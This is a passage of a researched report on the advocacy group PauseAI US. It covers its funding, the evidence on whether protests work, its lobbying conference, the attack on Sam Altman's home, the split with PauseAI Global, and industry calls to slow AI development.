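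By SFF's own description, Tallinn kept more control in 2024 than either account implied. He has also described his approach as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, so the conflict of interest is real. But he already held these investments when his money paid for Elmore's 2023 grant, and SFF's volunteers gave her speculation grants after that, so his investments alone cannot explain why she received nothing in the main round. The recommenders may have doubted that protest worked or that this group was good at it, and the research addresses only the first doubt.

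### What the research on protest can support

The effects of a protest are hard to measure because people protest most where a cause is already popular. If a party does well in towns that held large rallies, the rallies may have won votes, or the party's existing supporters may have both rallied and voted. Researchers get around this by comparing places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it did not. Unexpected rain keeps people at home and is unrelated to their politics, so the comparison comes close to assigning protests at random.

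Dickens explained one such study in his review of the research, *Do protests work* (2025). Madestam and colleagues (2013) examined the Tea Party rallies held across the United States on April 15, 2009, to oppose taxes and government spending. In data from 2,758 counties, rain on that day lowered the Republican share of the vote in a later election by 1.55 percentage points. Each additional protester added about 12.6 Republican votes. Representatives from areas where it rained that day also voted somewhat less conservatively afterward.

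Madestam and colleagues checked whether something other than rain could explain their results. Rain on the day of the rallies did not predict how counties had voted in 2008, before the rallies. Neighboring counties share the same weather, which can make a coincidence look like a pattern, so they also repeated the analysis using rain on 627 other dates. Almost none of those dates produced as large an effect.

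Dickens found five natural experiments of this general kind. He rejected one, on the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, because rain in the weeks before the protests seemed to affect the vote almost as much as rain during them. In another, violent protests in the 1960s reduced support among white voters. He combined the remaining three, on the Tea Party, the 2017 Women's March and the first Earth Day in 1970, and got an average gain of 1.59 percentage points. For Earth Day, he had to use later opinion surveys instead of votes.

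He then tested how much unpublished failures could matter by adding, for each real study, an imaginary one of the same precision that found no effect. The average gain fell to 0.80 points and was barely statistically significant. He concluded with 90% confidence that protests work in some contexts. He also disclosed that he had given money to PauseAI US and would prefer to find that protests work. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, he acknowledges that he made his 2024 donations to the two PauseAI groups before doing the review, on a guess that protests were effective.

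The evidence on radical flanks is weaker. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) describes a study by Ostarek and colleagues (2024) of Just Stop Oil, a British group known for disruptive climate protests. Pollsters asked people about Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, just before and after a wave of Just Stop Oil protests in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. In 2023, Elmore predicted the same effect for AI safety. However, the study didn't randomly assign people to see the protests, so other news could have changed opinion over the same period. Climate Emergency Fund also funds climate protest, so it has an interest in the result.

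A reader responding to *Protest movements*, a report by Social Change Lab, also argued that polls taken before and after British protests may pick up people giving the answers they think are expected of them. Even if the rise in support was genuine, half the British public already supported Friends of the Earth. AI safety organizations were much less familiar in 2024, and people can hardly warm to a moderate group by comparison with a radical one if they have never heard of the moderate group.

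The successful protests that Dickens pooled were quite different from Elmore's. They were all large, nationwide and American, and he noted that their demands could not have been far outside the Overton window. He thought a more radical demand might be more likely to backfire. The 25 people at Elmore's Meta protest would have moved around 315 votes at the Tea Party's rate, or 75 at the Women's March's rate of roughly three votes per protester. Even these figures may be too high, because a small crowd may not have a proportional share of a large crowd's effect.

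A protest of a few dozen people can only have an effect through others, such as a journalist who reports on it or a volunteer who stays to help organize a bigger one. Dickens assumed that protests cause news coverage, and Elmore's first protest did get attention, but coverage had already fallen by her second. A donor in 2024 most needed an estimate of how often a group this small grows into a large movement, and the studies don't provide one.

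Social Change Lab recommended funding many groups at once. According to *Protest movements*, Climate Advocacy Lab's summary of Social Change Lab's findings, most protest movements achieve little, but a few achieve enough to justify funding a whole portfolio. That is a reasonable defense of Colbourn's gift, given how few groups were organizing AI protests in the United States. It also means that any one such gift will probably achieve little.

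### Whether protest would polarize the issue

Elmore answered questions about her fundraiser two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. One reader asked whether an administration focused on competition with China would make lobbying for a pause harder, and whether public advocacy might turn AI safety into a partisan issue. If the cause became identified with one party, the other might oppose even modest safety rules.

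Elmore answered that PauseAI US was "avowedly bipartisan" and would protest and lobby for the same proposal whoever held office. She thought effective altruists tended to abandon causes that met political opposition, which she saw as a reason to stay. She expected conflict between the industry and the public, and thought AI safety needed someone to represent it in politics. She also described her supporters as a coalition who could all want a pause without agreeing on why. They included artists worried about copyright, actors worried about digital replicas, climate activists and people afraid of extinction.

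This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI safety can stay out of politics, because lawmakers will make decisions about AI whether or not safety advocates take part. It is less convincing on polarization, because a cause can become attached to one party even if the organization promoting it is neutral. A coalition of artists, actors and climate activists could look left-wing to a Republican office. De Simone's meetings with both parties were a more practical safeguard.

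The Tea Party study is also a worrying sign for a bipartisan movement. Rain on the day of the rallies reduced Republican votes without increasing Democratic ones, which Dickens takes to suggest that the rallies brought out sympathizers and did not change anyone's mind. Turning out sympathizers is a success for a movement that wants one party to win, but PauseAI US would have to find them in both parties, because an international treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate.

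## Growth, the split with PauseAI Global and funders' limits, 2025–2026

PauseAI US survived the funding shortage of late 2024 and began 2025 with a small reserve. According to Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax returns, it took in $288,319 in 2024, its first year, and spent $249,095. It ended the year with $113,534 in cash but owed $64,676 to its officers and key employees, probably mostly salary that Elmore had deferred. Manifund reported granting PauseAI US $100,000 that year, so about a third of its income was money donors had given to fund the first half of 2025.

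Salaries, benefits and payroll taxes made up 83% of the spending, while travel and advertising together cost less than $2,700. PauseAI US put the cost of its lobbying at $21,752, roughly half of what the spending test would have allowed, so the overall cap was not yet limiting it. Five unpaid directors oversaw its three employees. One director was Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI Global, so the two organizations were still close even though they were legally separate.

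Around the end of 2025, Elmore projected a yearly budget of $440,000 for PauseAI US, about 77% more than the group had spent in 2024. She wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that she hoped to raise $1 million in 2026, partly to hire a fourth person. No tax return for 2025 has turned up, so it is unclear how much she raised that year. She had stopped trying to win over effective altruists, who had provided much of her early funding, because she no longer thought persuading them was worth the time. When a commenter took her fundraising troubles as a sign that major funders were unenthusiastic, she replied that the group had many funders.

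### Local groups and PauseCon

The number of volunteers changed more. By its own undated count, PauseAI US has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted over 5,000 calls and emails. As of November 2024, De Simone had spoken to only 16 congressional offices. The count of calls is rough because the group relied on callers to report their calls on an online form. The group was trying to raise $10,000 for software that would log calls automatically, and nine supporters had given $6,375.

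About 500 of the calls opposed preemption, a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In its August 2025 newsletter, PauseAI US called the defeat of preemption "a tale of grassroots victory". The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal, so the calls are unlikely to have decided the outcome. The victory was temporary, since the December newsletter was about preemption again.

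PauseAI US held its largest event, PauseCon, in Washington from April 11 to 14, 2026. The invitation, *PauseCon US*, described it as the group's first nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying. Volunteers made signs, swapped methods and practiced for meetings with their representatives' staff. One organizer had recruited people waiting in line at a music festival, and others immediately planned to copy the idea.

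The training taught volunteers to make two main requests of each office, that it support a global treaty halting frontier AI and that it publicly acknowledge that AI might cause human extinction. If an office would not go that far, volunteers could ask it to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Participants disagreed over whether the bill was serious regulation or mainly a way to send a message. To answer the objection about China, volunteers learned to point out that Chinese leaders would not want to lose control of AI either.

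De Simone arranged meetings for at least 60 people. One participant, who worked for another AI safety organization, found the congressional staff curious but hard to read, since it is their job to be polite. A House member who was supposed to attend one meeting only had time to say hello between votes. The participant's representatives were all Democrats, who had little power over the Republican-controlled committees. The meetings may have created opportunities, but the participant thought much would depend on whether volunteers followed up.

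On April 13, the volunteers rallied in front of the Capitol with a permit from the Capitol Police, as PauseAI had advertised. In *A future worth fighting for*, De Simone put the crowd at close to 100 and said the conference had brought advocates from 18 states. By that count, the rally drew about four times as many people as Elmore's first protest. The participant saw few passersby stop, but thought the rally helped the volunteers see themselves as people who stand up to Congress together. For a crowd that size, keeping volunteers involved probably matters more than impressing passersby.

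Elmore's strategy combined polite requests to politicians for help with condemnation of the people who worked in the AI industry. In her own talk at the conference, she called for "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", while the workshop taught volunteers to have courteous, professional conversations.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The day before PauseCon opened, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with an incendiary weapon. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. He allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Goldman reported that the man had posted on PauseAI Global's Discord server, including a message in December 2025 that it was "time to actually act".

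His connection with the organization was slight, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). He had joined its public server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had held no role, joined no campaign and attended no event. PauseAI Global condemned the attack and banned him. A moderator began deleting his messages, which was routine after a ban, but stopped when the group realized investigators might need them.

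Elmore learned of the attack when she landed in Washington for the conference. She told Goldman that her group had always been clear about its position on violence and was being "smeared". She also said that the server belonged to PauseAI Global and was separate from the channels PauseAI US used for organizing. Less than five months later, PauseAI Global stressed that the two organizations were separate.

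Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of PauseAI and Stop AI, accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence. But she argued that constant warnings of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. The suspect had no role in PauseAI, but this does not refute her argument, because people can absorb an idea without joining the group that spreads it. Still, one suspect who read many things and belonged to several online communities is weak evidence for her claim.

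Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it was wrong to blame violence on the existence of protest groups. He warned that ignoring the groups' concerns could feed resentment and push people on the margins toward extreme behavior. PauseAI Global similarly argued that peaceful movements give frightened people something else to do. According to Stop AI, the suspect had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. If the allegations are true, neither the forum nor its rule against violent talk prevented the attack.

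### The disendorsement

By then PauseAI Global had a new chief executive, Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning engineer who had led its French chapter, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. After the attack, the organization set out its own approach in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. It wanted to bring citizens, politicians and the industry into discussion with one another. It rejected personal attacks because it considered them unethical and because they might fail.

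*The moral critic of the AI industry*, a December 2025 interview with Elmore, opens with her one-word comment on a researcher's move to Anthropic, "Sellout". She had also written on X that it was wrong to work for AI companies, to defend them or to have friends with a stake in destroying humanity. She did not think there was a right way to tell people this, because their real objection was to being told they were doing wrong.

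Around the start of September 2026, Fournes emailed supporters that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". He said his organization would criticize harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character as incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. He thought the AI safety community was beginning to support a pause and wanted to make it easy for people to change their minds. He also said he looked forward to working with US supporters. One volunteer who received the email found the situation confusing and asked how Americans should now direct their activism.

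The email set off a long argument online. Several people who disliked Elmore's conduct also rejected the reason Fournes gave for the break. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, wrote that in PauseAI Global's position he would be frantic to cut ties with PauseAI US. When asked whether he agreed with the email's reasoning, he said he was not endorsing all of it.

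### Character or actions

Fournes's rule helps a movement that needs converts, because someone who works at an AI company can admit that a project was dangerous without admitting to being a bad person. Many of PauseAI Global's staff and volunteers had worked in the industry, so the group had reason to believe such people could change sides. An organization can also check what a company did much more easily than why its employees did it. One commenter suggested that PauseAI should publish the facts, such as a broken safety commitment, and let individuals draw their own conclusions about the people involved.

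Some evidence suggested that Elmore's approach drove away people who agreed with her. When a reader of *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* told her that her tone was alienating potential supporters, she took it as a threat to withhold support. Another commenter pointed out that this reader had worked with De Simone on a project arguing for grassroots lobbying of Congress. A supporter of PauseAI's British group said they had hesitated to join because they thought Elmore spoke for the whole movement.

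Elmore argues that people join AI companies partly because the work is prestigious, and that polite criticism of a company's policies does little to change that. Some might refuse the job if friends and colleagues thought less of them for taking it. She has also argued that polite criticism is easy to ignore in an emergency, that an angry confrontation can be the first step toward someone changing their mind, and that public callouts bring in donations and volunteers. One of her readers agreed about recruitment, saying that bluntness attracted people who were tired of effective altruism's reluctance to criticize its own institutions.

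Character also matters in deciding who should control powerful AI. If a company asks the public to trust it with a dangerous technology, the public needs to know whether its leaders keep their promises, and a record of broken promises is evidence about their character. Calling it a form of violence to judge leaders' character this way stretches the word too far and makes it harder to explain what is wrong with actual violence, as PauseAI Global had needed to do clearly in April.

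Fournes's rule is therefore too broad as worded, but he had good reason to want a separation. An accusation about someone's motives should rest on evidence that a neutral reader can follow. Even an ally who often agreed with Elmore's moral judgments said she sometimes published them without explaining her reasoning enough. Volunteers in other countries shared the PauseAI name with her and had to answer for what she published, though they had no say over it.

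Some commenters hoped for a radical flank effect, in which Elmore's harshness would make PauseAI Global look reasonable. But the effect depends on the public telling the two groups apart, which is hard when both are called PauseAI.

The argument also extended to punishment. In an earlier essay, Elmore had imagined the public turning on AI developers after a disaster, and compared the reckoning that might follow to the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders. Critics took this as a threat, since the Nuremberg tribunal sentenced people to death for crimes that no law had clearly defined beforehand. Her defenders replied that societies use trials instead of violence. That fairly describes an ordinary prosecution, but Nuremberg was a poor comparison for someone trying to keep her movement clear of any suggestion of violence.

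### What it meant for money

A commenter on the split reported that SFF had stopped funding all advocacy and anything resembling a call for violence, supposedly including jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. The commenter also said SFF had told PauseAI Global that it could not receive funding for these reasons. This is one person's account, not SFF's statement of its policy. If the account is accurate, it was a large change for a fund that had supported lobbying groups in 2024.

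The commenter suspected that fear of upsetting large funders had made PauseAI Global too cautious. Others thought that donors disliked PauseAI US and avoided PauseAI Global because of the shared name. Both could be true, but a ban on all advocacy would have excluded PauseAI Global no matter what Elmore wrote on X. Disowning her could only have helped with funders who objected to her in particular, or with the part of SFF's reported policy that concerned violence.

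PauseAI Global needed the money. Da Rui and Fournes wrote in a 2026 appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, that the group had worked for three years in more than 15 countries on less than $600,000 and would run out of money in October 2026. PauseAI US had projected spending nearly three-quarters of that sum in a single year. Goldman reported in April that PauseAI Global's largest funder was the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter had given the movement its name.

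The appeal described PauseAI US only as a distinct organization with different leaders and a different approach. One reader objected that donors could not judge PauseAI Global without knowing how the two groups had developed together. PauseAI Global's representative replied that the group was preparing a fuller account and wanted to get the details right. Donors had a legitimate interest in this history because the groups shared a name, so one's reputation could affect the other's income.

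In an undated notice on its Manifund page, PauseAI US says it no longer works with Manifund because Manifund hired Caroline Ellison. Ellison was a senior figure in the group of companies around FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and she pleaded guilty to fraud.

PauseAI US probably lost little at first, because it no longer needed a fiscal sponsor and had already moved its fundraising to other platforms to save on fees. But leaving for good meant giving up a place where donors open to unusual projects looked for them.

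### Company leaders call for a slower pace

The debate over AI moved toward PauseAI's position during 2026. Around June, PauseAI Global told its readers that Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Reletter's *PauseAI's Substack*. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development.

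Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed letting governments block risky training runs and having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

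This was still far from what Elmore wanted, since Amodei opposed a general pause. But the head of a leading AI company had proposed a plan to slow AI development, which is the kind of moderate step her theory predicts.

One would also expect it if the companies' own employees had become alarmed. Advocates did not necessarily credit protests. A call to action on Fournes's forum page dated the sudden opening in the debate to a resignation and the events that followed. It urged readers to contact journalists, lobby politicians and join protests while the opportunity lasted, treating protest as a way to use the opening, not as its cause.

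Two accounts suggest how public pressure might work on politicians. According to da Rui and Fournes, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI Global at a conference in Brussels in February but asked for more public support. This suggests that pressure would be useful and that the movement had not yet created enough of it. At PauseCon, a local organizer said he had contacted his representative's office repeatedly for weeks until it came around. He is the only source for this story, which involves persistent lobbying rather than a protest.
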